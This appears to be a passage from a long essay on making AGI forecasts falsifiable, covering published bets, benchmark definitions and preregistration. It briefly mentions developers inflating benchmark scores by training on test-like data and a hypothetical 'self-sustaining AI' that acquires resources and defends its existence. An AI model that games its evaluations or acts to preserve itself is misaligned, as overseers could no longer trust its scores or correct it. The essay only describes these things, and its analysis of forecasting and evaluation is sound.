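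The crux came with five probabilities. Four months later, after o1-preview's jump in performance on obfuscated Blocksworld, eggsyntax revised all five in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). In the table, "prize mark" means solving 85% of the puzzles on ARC's open leaderboard.

| Forecast | June 2024 | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
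| LLMs on their own reach the prize mark before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation of LLMs reaches it with Python and a simple loop | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that reaches it in the same way | 75% | about 90% |
| The current architecture, with tools, improves until it can do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

In eggsyntax's view, the first forecast had come true. On ARC's public puzzles, GPT-4o had scored 9% and o1-preview scored 21.2%. But o1-preview also used much more computation while answering, so its gain confirms a forecast about scaling only if "scaling" is read broadly. As eggsyntax pointed out, this mattered less for the crux, which was whether LLMs could reason generally at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary LLM, also reached 21%, which is better evidence for the forecast as worded.

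The three forecasts about the prize depend on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the LLM. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer, interactive test, with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast that GPT-6 Astra would score at least 85% would have been right only with the second software. For the forecasts that allow tools, eggsyntax limited calls to the model to 10,000 per problem, which removes some of the ambiguity.

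The last forecast matters most for AGI, but eggsyntax conceded it wasn't "really operationalizable at all" and wasn't willing to bet on either side of it at 65%. Going from 65% to 80% raises the odds from about 1.9:1 to 4:1. By Bayes' rule, eggsyntax was treating the new evidence as about 2.2 times as likely in a world where LLMs go on to do original AI research as in one where they don't. Readers can't judge whether 2.2 is reasonable without knowing what counts as original research. GPT-5.6 Sol has since written new heuristics for a planning program, along with proofs, which could count. Under a stricter definition, METR's finding that models produced no useful designs for new AI evaluations would count against the forecast.

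Some commenters rejected the crux itself. One argued that a missing ingredient would make timelines more uncertain rather than longer, because a smaller system that had the ingredient might become powerful very quickly. Another expected LLMs to find a better architecture before they reached AGI, and so thought the ability that mattered was the narrower one of searching for new algorithms.

In the discussion of the second post, eggsyntax tried a more detailed definition that included deduction and other kinds of inference, almost no errors, independence from any one subject, and a consistent internal model of the problem. A commenter objected that people make many errors and seldom have fully consistent models. In reply, eggsyntax agreed that at least some of these criteria described a scale rather than a threshold. A crux about whether LLMs "can" reason generally needs a cutoff on that scale,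 and nobody in the discussion proposed one.

### Tests that come too late, or never

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted that no known method of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. Ruthenis expected LLMs to become very useful tools, and thought AGI would probably not arrive before 2030. Some of the predictions are falsifiable, including one that reports of AI models producing innovations on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Anthropic's report that its model found the core 3-SAT algorithm with no human input is strong evidence against this prediction. The algorithm is real, though the company may have had many failures that it didn't publish.

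Ruthenis also said in advance that if AI "solved" mathematics, the consequences would be hard to estimate and the other predictions might no longer hold. Naming this exception was useful because readers knew which surprise would matter most, but Ruthenis didn't define "solved". After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one reader could conclude that the exception applies, while another could object that OpenAI's model had produced solutions or progress on only about 9% of the problems it received.

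#### "No progress"

Ruthenis wrote that LLMs still seemed as terrible at staying on target through long, complex tasks as they had been in the days of GPT-3.5. A related claim is that they have made "no progress" on hierarchical planning, or dividing a goal into sub-goals and those into smaller steps.

Claims about AI progress can only be tested with a measure that can detect partial progress. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and three successive models go wrong after 10, 30 and 60 steps. Anyone who only checks whether the job was finished will see no improvement until a model finishes it.

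METR's time horizons can show partial progress, and they have grown rapidly. Ruthenis discounted METR's tasks because they were much tidier than real work, and METR accepts that they are. A sceptic could propose untidy tasks and predict that performance on them will stay flat. A commenter on *A Bear Case* suggested several, including playing new games against average people, completing jobs on freelance websites and graduating from a remote university. A METR researcher replied that they would very much like to measure the first two. The degree would be much harder to use as a test because it takes a person years.

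#### Founding a new science

Some sceptics name a result that would change their minds, such as an AI system founding a new scientific field. They argue that a model could pass any easier test by adapting solutions from its training data. Their position is falsifiable, but very few people have founded a field, and AI could automate most research jobs or speed up AI development several times over without doing so. Such a test would therefore settle the argument too late for the forecast to be of much use.

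One commenter complained that Ruthenis had named no serious intermediate steps on the way to AGI. Another defended the list, arguing that people have often wrongly assumed that a task needed general intelligence, as they did with chess. The second commenter accepted that, as a result, nobody may see AGI coming until just before it arrives.

An earlier test is possible. If an AI system reasons in the way that sceptics say LLMs can't, it should be able to solve harder and harder research problems when it has more time for one continuous line of reasoning, without needing much more human supervision. The extra time should also help it much more than making thousands of separate attempts and picking the most common answer. A tester could plot the difficulty of the problems solved against the length of the reasoning, and a curve that soon flattened would favor the sceptics.

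#### Looking inside instead

Another position is that no test of behaviour would be convincing, because LLMs have read so much that nobody knows which problems are new to them. People who take this position may hope that researchers will one day define general intelligence mathematically and look for it inside a network. Hanna and Ameisen did something similar for latent planning, but they first had to specify what they were looking for. Until someone does that for general intelligence, inspecting a network can't settle whether the network has it.

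A thought experiment shows how hard it can be to turn "understanding" into a test. Developers could train a model on data with every mention of angular momentum removed, show it a few examples, and see whether it can use the idea. This test is hard to specify because angular momentum appears in much of physics and the mathematics around it. The cross product, an operation on vectors, is part of its modern definition, although physicists worked with angular momentum before anyone wrote down the cross product. Leaving the cross product in the data gives the model a large hint, but taking it out may remove mathematics that the model needs for other reasons.

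#### Optimists without a test

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Their claims are therefore as hard to refute as the claim that LLMs lack real understanding.

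Elon Musk gives dates for his predictions. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates a similar forecast of his as mostly false, though the uneven abilities of AI systems made it difficult to evaluate. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that Musk just pushed back the date. But the new claim is easier to test, because one digital task at which a human expert still beats every AI system would refute it. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply.

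### Can a concept be right before anyone can define it?

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Eliezer Yudkowsky for predictions that Yudkowsky had made in advance using his ideas about intelligence. The request was reasonable, because fitting a theory to known results is much easier than predicting them.

One reply to this kind of demand is that a concept can refer to something real before anyone can define it. People could tell that one bath was hotter than another long before thermometers existed. If they had refused to talk about heat until they had an exact definition, nobody would have known what a thermometer should measure. "Understanding" and "general intelligence" could be in the same position now.

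The defence is sound, but people who felt two baths mostly agreed about which was hotter, so others had a reason to trust the concept. If a forecaster can't define "real understanding" and is the only one who can recognise it, other people have no such reason. They can't check the forecast or give the forecaster credit if it was right.

Forecasters could reduce this problem without defining real understanding. Several sceptics who believe they share a concept of it could independently rate the same unlabelled transcripts, some written by people and some by models. If their ratings agreed, they would probably be responding to the same feature of the transcripts, though they would still have to rule out something trivial such as writing style. They could then predict how the next model's transcripts would score.

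#### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Yudkowsky argued that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a warning sign people had agreed on in advance. Mowshowitz quotes him as calling it "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign" of dangerously advanced AI. He added that only a week before the proof, forecasters had still expected it in 2035. Naming the problem in advance answers one objection, that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it.

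Yudkowsky's warning isn't falsifiable, because he expects a possible threat of extinction in the "unpredictably immediate future", and a year without a catastrophe wouldn't contradict that. His reason for worrying is easier to test. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. If similar methods kept failing in other fields where answers are easy to check, he would be wrong about this.

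He and Ruthenis may be closer to agreeing on what would settle their disagreement than their conclusions suggest. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to work mainly where answers are easy to check, but doubted that it would produce major new ideas even in mathematics, because nobody can easily check whether an idea will prove important. So they could ask whether improving AI is more like proving a theorem or choosing a promising line of research. To test this, researchers would need to let AI systems choose and run their own research projects, then measure whether the resulting models learned more from the same amount of computation.

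### Alexander's bet on five pictures

In 2022, image models were bad at compositionality, or combining the parts of a description correctly. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the objects and colours but mixed up the arrangement. He expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought the model had no real picture of the world, and that truly solving compositionality was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building AGI.

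They bet $100. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander would choose, and generate ten images for each. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image had the scene "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would decide if they disagreed. The prompts asked for:

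- a woman in a library, in stained glass, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth;
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat;
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick;
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

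#### Winning too early

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because the original bet hadn't asked for a robot. Another Google model, Parti, satisfied two prompts within the limit and a third in its eleventh image.

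Readers objected, so Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had ten of its raters look at the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama, because its bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached to its tail. No rater thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. In a further comparison, some people noticed that the cat prompt was ambiguous, since it could mean the man is wearing the hat.

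Alexander withdrew the claim. The terms set a single test date, so an early success could not have settled the bet, however good the pictures were. He and Vitor could have avoided the argument by adding a clause about early wins or by waiting until 2025 to judge the pictures.

| When | Model | Who judged | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
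| September 2022 | Imagen, same images | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | a LessWrong user | 4 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 |

The LessWrong user's score is from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. The table shows that people who accepted the same prompts could still differ by two when they scored the same pictures. "Correct in every particular" is a strict standard, but it doesn't specify how red a ball must look to count as red. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the basketballs in his second evaluation looked more orange than red.

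Metaculus' question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) required a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters had to predict Chen's judgment as well as the progress of image models. The community forecast a 90% chance of yes, but the question resolved no. The forecasters may have judged the models' progress fairly well and still underestimated how strict Chen would be.

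#### What the win established

GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern accepted the last ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and announced results without consulting him. Alexander agreed in *Open Thread 390* that this was bad behaviour, and apologised. The date, number of images, threshold and named judge prevented an argument about the final result. The earlier arguments arose because the terms had no rule for changing a prompt or claiming an early win.

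The rule of ten images also made the bet easier to win than it looks. If a model draws a scene correctly with probability q, its chance of at least one correct image in ten is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

For q = 0.2, that is 89%. If its errors were independent, a model with a 20% chance of getting each picture right on every prompt would pass at least three of the five prompts, and so win, about 99% of the time. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, so this didn't affect the verdict, but a narrower win would have been weak evidence that a model could compose scenes reliably.

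In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the prompts could have entered the training data, since they had been public for three years, and that five prompts were a small sample. He asked GPT-4o to draw a row of five characters, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed on four consecutive attempts.

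Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and that his own post had included a complicated prompt it got wrong. His first point fairly answers the worry about training data. Marcus was right about the size of the sample, and the word "master" went well beyond the terms of the bet. They could have reduced this disagreement by having the judge publish only the rules for writing prompts in advance, then write new prompts on the day of the test.

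Marcus predicted that clear failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. His essay already contains most of the terms for a bet. He says he found half a dozen failures in under an hour, each obvious to a teenager. He could predict that someone with access to the best image model will again find at least six in an hour, and name the people who will judge whether they are obvious.

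### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus has a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. (Each has promised to donate his amount even if he wins, but to a charity he chooses himself.)

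At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. Early forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

| Task, in short | Where judges could disagree |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | What shows that a system knows when to laugh |
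| Answer questions about new novels reliably, including what the text only implies | How many errors "reliably" allows |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious inventions | Whether the writing is good enough |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | How many games a system may fail to learn |
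| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Whether a brief is persuasive |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | How hard they must look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human involvement | Literary merit, and how much help is "little" |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with the same limit on help | The same |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, with the same limit on help | The same, and how soon anyone can recognise a paradigm shift |
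| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Little, once the judges have chosen the papers |

The bet's judges can credit a task that is technically feasible with roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried it. This avoids the problem that Metaculus's weaker AGI question has with its Atari game. The terms rule out using ten completely separate systems but allow reasonable tailoring for each task. Marcus and Brundage excluded robotics so that the result wouldn't depend on hardware.

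The mathematician Daniel Litt had concerns about the original proof task, and the revised version is the most exact of the ten tasks. The proofs may use only results from existing libraries of formal mathematics, or results that the system can build up from those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. Marcus and Brundage left that limit to be announced. To pass, the system must convert all 20 papers. Even a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

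#### The three hardest tasks

Brundage can still win the bet if an AI system fails two of the tasks. Three of them require a prize-level book, screenplay and scientific discovery, so he would lose if the system did every other task but none of these.

Marcus and Brundage agree that it would be strong evidence of generality if AI completed eight of the tasks. They don't claim that completing only seven would be strong evidence against it. One of the tasks is to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, which most people can't do. If AI completed seven and Marcus won, someone who defines AGI as the ability to do most ordinary work could still reasonably say that AGI had arrived.

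#### One year before the deadline

*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero", but he is a party to the bet and did not assess the tasks one by one. Nobody appears to have run a test under the agreed terms, so zero may be the correct count of tasks passed, but it is a poor measure of how close AI systems are to passing them. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, which suggests the proof task is within reach, though the proofs were the model's own and did not come from papers chosen by judges.

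The discovery task may cause more trouble. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but argued that it required extensive guidance from Alpöge over several months. He is probably right that it doesn't count under the terms of the bet, since Alpöge himself describes guiding the approach. The 3-SAT algorithm is a better candidate for Brundage, because Anthropic reports no human input. The judges would still have to decide whether choosing the problem counts as involvement, and whether a result in theoretical computer science can be "Nobel-calibre" when the subject has no Nobel Prize.

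Litt's own bet shows that a vague standard needn't lead to a dispute. He bet against AI's ability to write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and conceded in 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Mathematicians already have journals and referees who apply roughly that standard, but Marcus and Brundage have to appoint their own referees. Their terms require only a panel that both accept, which would have broad discretion and perhaps months to decide.

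They could still make a dispute less likely by naming the judges before more results come in. The judges could then rule on past cases, such as whether the 3-SAT algorithm was produced with "little or no human involvement". Each side would know how the judges interpret that phrase before a system produces the discovery, book or screenplay that decides the bet.

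## Do more exact definitions solve the problem?

A bet with vague terms can still be settled if the bettors name judges early, but most people who argue about AI haven't agreed on any terms. Four remedies might help them: dropping the disputed word, turning the concept into a score, rating tasks and models on the same scales, and registering predictions in advance. All four make some claims easier to refute. But developers can train a model to pass an exact test, and the test may go out of date or miss what people cared about.

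### Dropping the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if the two sides agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to describe them. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. People can agree about every movement and still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because he passes north, east, south and west of it but never gets behind it.

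Asking both sides to define their terms often fails, because people can use a word well without being able to define it. Chalmers suggests a method that doesn't require definitions:

1. Bar the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough test, agreeing on the new sentence should lead them to agree on the old one.
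3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

Suppose a sceptic says "LLMs cannot plan", an optimist disagrees, and both have read Corrêa and colleagues' results. If they could not use the words "plan" and "reason", they could try these sentences instead.

| Sentence without the word | Do they still disagree? |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid sequences of actions for 231 of 360 new problems with random names. | No. Both accept the count. |
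| It would do about as well in domains with unfamiliar rules. | Probably, and a test could settle it. |
| It chooses actions by comparing their predicted results inside the network. | Perhaps, and researchers would have to look inside the model. |
| A delivery firm could safely use its output without a checking program. | Perhaps. The answer depends on its error rate and on what errors cost. |

Chalmers would call this dispute partly verbal, because whether the 231 successes count as planning depends on what "planning" means. The other three sentences are about the model and its use.

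He also points out that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while another two have a factual dispute over the same sentence. Kambhampati and LeCun both doubt that LLMs plan. Without the word "plan", Kambhampati would still be making claims about guarantees and unfamiliar problems, while LeCun would be making a claim about the mechanism. An experiment could prove one of them wrong without affecting the other's view.

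The main weakness of barring a word is that people tend to replace it with a near-synonym. A sceptic who can't say "plan" might say that the model produces the right steps but doesn't "understand" the problem. Chalmers's answer is to bar that word too and try again. He allows an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express the disagreement, as may be true of "good", but thinks such cases are rare. A sceptic who can say only that LLMs lack "real" planning would have to argue that planning is one of these basic concepts. That is hard to believe, because researchers have already described four kinds of planning in other words.

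Sometimes people can't set a disputed word aside because a law or contract depends on its meaning, as Chalmers notes. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, could hardly ignore the meaning of "AGI" while their contract used it. Chalmers's practice is to replace a disputed word with numbered versions, such as "AGI₁" and "AGI₂". *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* also objects that he assumes we control what our words mean. A forecaster who writes "AGI₁" in a paper won't stop newspapers from printing "AGI".

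#### Narrower milestones

When each AI system could do only one thing, such as detect credit card fraud, "AGI" was a useful name for something very different and far away. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people can use the term for systems that may arrive years apart. Someone who says everything will change "once we have AGI" could instead name the change and the ability that would cause it.

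The AI Futures Project does this with its automated researcher, and Cotra does it with her self-sufficient AI population. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors describe several more such systems in *A Definition of AGI*. These include "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, "recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without people, and "replacement AI", which could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Any of these could come before or after AGI. A health ministry needs a date for pandemic AI and an employment ministry needs one for replacement AI, and they can't get either from a date for AGI.

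These milestones are also vague in borderline cases. Hendrycks and colleagues' "self-sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A program that earned money and rented its own servers might qualify even if people still ran the power stations, but it would not meet Cotra's standard.

Cotra's milestone is also impossible to test directly, because it concerns what would happen if every human died. Testers could check parts of it, such as whether AI systems can run a power station for a year with nobody on site. A failure would be evidence that the systems are not self-sufficient. Passing several such tests would not show that the systems could do everything at once, including mining the materials for spare parts.

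### Scoring the concept

Hendrycks and colleagues keep the term "AGI" and quantify it. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Marcus is a co-author, so at least one prominent critic of LLMs has accepted the same measure as people who expect AGI soon.

The measure comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing correlations between people's scores on many mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten areas, gave each 10% of the total score, and divided each into narrower abilities.

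| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge quickly and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
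| Total | 27% | 57% |

Planning is part of reasoning about new problems and is worth 1% of the total score, which GPT-5 earned but GPT-4 didn't. The sample question is the 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik that a commenter on eggsyntax's post had complained about. Someone might think planning is the main thing LLMs lack, yet a model that acquired it would gain only one point.

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models. The score has nevertheless made a more exact forecast possible. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

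Khoja's forecast specifies a score and a date but not who will grade. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and accept that different graders may reach different totals. A bet on Khoja's forecast would therefore need a named grader.

#### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would also be reasonable. Leaving out sight, hearing and speed would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63%, while making the three kinds of memory worth half the total would lower it to 48%. Whether GPT-5 is "more than halfway to AGI" therefore depends on the weights. With either change, GPT-5 would still be far ahead of GPT-4, which would score 34% and 25% respectively.

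*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory behind the ten areas from the later choices about how to test and score them. The areas come from a theory of human ability that predates this dispute, which makes it harder to choose a set that favors a particular model. But the weights, the adapted tests and the grading are specific to AI, so anyone who reports a score should disclose them.

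Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking an average at all, because strong areas can then make up for weak ones. A system with full marks in nine areas and no ability to store memories would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same problem, and recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati instead uses a family of averages:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

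Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten areas. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise weak areas more heavily, and as p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati averages the results for values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%.

One very low score can greatly change the stricter measure, the geometric mean. A zero in any area makes the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number is one millionth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. If it were one thousandth, the mean would be about 31%. Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of 0% for storing memories. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about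 55% instead of 16%. A forecaster who saw only the geometric mean might think AGI had come much closer.

This argument matters less near the top of the scale. A system that scores 95% has lost only five points, so it must score at least 50% in every area, and its geometric mean must be at least 93%. The choice of average therefore greatly affects how far away AGI seems, but has little effect on whether Khoja's forecast comes true.

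#### Human tests for machines

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories partly because Hendrycks and colleagues don't count external tools as memory. They say searching stored documents can hide a weakness. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* asks why they still let GPT-5 write out its reasoning, which also uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. This is a good objection, and a tenth of the score depends on the answer. Excluding tools makes sense for a claim about the neural network alone, but an employer cares whether the whole system remembers last week's instructions.

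Human intelligence tests are informative partly because people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an analysis that did not find this pattern in language models, and conclude that the models' IQ scores are "effectively meaningless". Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting each ability separately, but a division of abilities that fits people may still fit machines badly.

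### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) also start from psychology but keep only the abilities they think are useful for describing AI. They consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI systems, although each makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

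Their aim is to predict whether a given model will solve a given problem. An average score can't do that. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of AIME problems, but this figure doesn't distinguish its chances on the easiest problem from its chances on the hardest. The method has three steps:

1. Rate the problems. Eighteen written guides describe how much a problem demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, or of knowledge in a given field, from level 0 to level 5 and above. An LLM applied them to 16,108 problems, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's.
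2. Rate the model. Testers run the model on these problems and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. The curves give an ability level on each scale.
3. Compare the two. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a problem has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the second demand is 4 and its second ability is only 2.

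To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, a predictor, on the ratings and the model's past results. In tests on 15 LLMs and 63 tasks, the predictor forecast success on individual problems better than programs that worked from the text of the problems, especially when the tasks or whole benchmarks were not in the predictor's training data. This is encouraging because a score often stops being useful once the task changes.

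The ratings also make explanations of a model's failures falsifiable. If a model fails because a problem requires too much logical reasoning, it should succeed on problems that require less but are otherwise similar. One scale measures "volume", or how much work a problem involves. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one, but require no more mathematical ability. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, researchers could have used such ratings to compare long puzzles with short ones that required equally difficult reasoning.

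The main limitation for forecasting is that the method predicts how a tested model will do on a new task, while AGI forecasters want to know about models that don't exist yet. The scales have no upper limit, but the current guides put everything from level 5 upwards in one group. Once models can solve most of those problems, somebody will have to write harder problems. Zhou and colleagues used benchmark questions and left interactive and subjective evaluations for later work.

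### Registering predictions first

A researcher can adopt any of these measures and still choose the most favorable result afterwards. Suppose a worthless theory has a 5% chance of looking right under any one analysis. If the researcher tries 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one looks right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher instead deposits a dated plan that names one analysis, the chance goes back to 5%.

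Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend making such predictions before anyone trains the larger model. They also ask for a theory that explains why a model of that size should have the ability. Without such a theory, even a correct prediction may be a lucky guess.

A registered prediction about planning might read as follows (the details are invented):

- Prediction: on 360 new planning problems, a company's next model will solve at least 90% as many with random strings as with ordinary names.
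- Main measure: the number of valid plans.
- Second measure: the average share of each plan that the model completes before its first error.
- Exception: if the model solves fewer than 100 problems with ordinary names, the result is inconclusive.

The second measure would help show whether the scoring rule caused a sudden jump in valid plans. Because of the exception, a model that solves just one problem under each condition does not confirm the prediction.

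Registration can't make a poor test better. It also fails if people register 20 predictions privately and publicise the one that came true, so the register has to be public and show every entry. Outsiders often don't know when a company will start training a model or how much computation it will use, so they may have to settle for registering predictions before the model's release. OpenAI's recorded forecasts for GPT-4 show that a developer can register predictions before training ends.

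### The costs of an exact test

Once a company knows which score will settle an argument, it can train its models to raise that score. Hendrycks and colleagues say companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on data very similar to the test. They recommend rewording questions or writing new ones of the same kind. Partly for this reason, they define tasks instead of fixing a list of questions. This makes the score harder to game but less exact, since two graders may choose questions of different difficulty.

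Tests also become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations "are being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure". The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses nine tests in its main index and lists fourteen others as "legacy" evaluations (*Intelligence Benchmarking*), including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the exam's creators rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch.

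ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the test's games as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% in the spring of 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard software. Anyone who had defined AGI as a high score on this test would have had to revise their forecast substantially within a few months. The AGI Society reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

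The early scores were also easy to misread. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, the scoring rule squares a model's efficiency relative to a person's. If a person needs 10 steps, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The rule is exact, but a reader who sees only a very low score can't tell whether the model finished games slowly or never finished them.

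A narrow definition can also leave out what people wanted to know. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the scored definition of AGI omits six physical or sensory areas from the theory of human cognition it is based on. Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote the definition, left these out deliberately and say the score doesn't directly predict automation. A reader worried about jobs could easily miss that warning and take a score of 100% to mean that machines can replace everyone.

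#### Work that a program cannot check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The easiest tests to define exactly are those that a program can mark, and developers can use the same kind of marking to reward a model during reinforcement learning. Exactly defined tests may therefore concentrate on the work that AI is best at and that developers can most easily improve.

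Suppose half of all work is verifiable and half is open-ended. Over a year, AI's success rate rises from 40% to 80% on the first half and from 20% to 30% on the second. Its overall rate rises 25 points, from 30% to 55%. A benchmark that covers only verifiable work would show a gain of 40 points, to 80%. METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations, despite their long time horizons on software tasks, suggests that benchmarks could overstate overall progress in this way.

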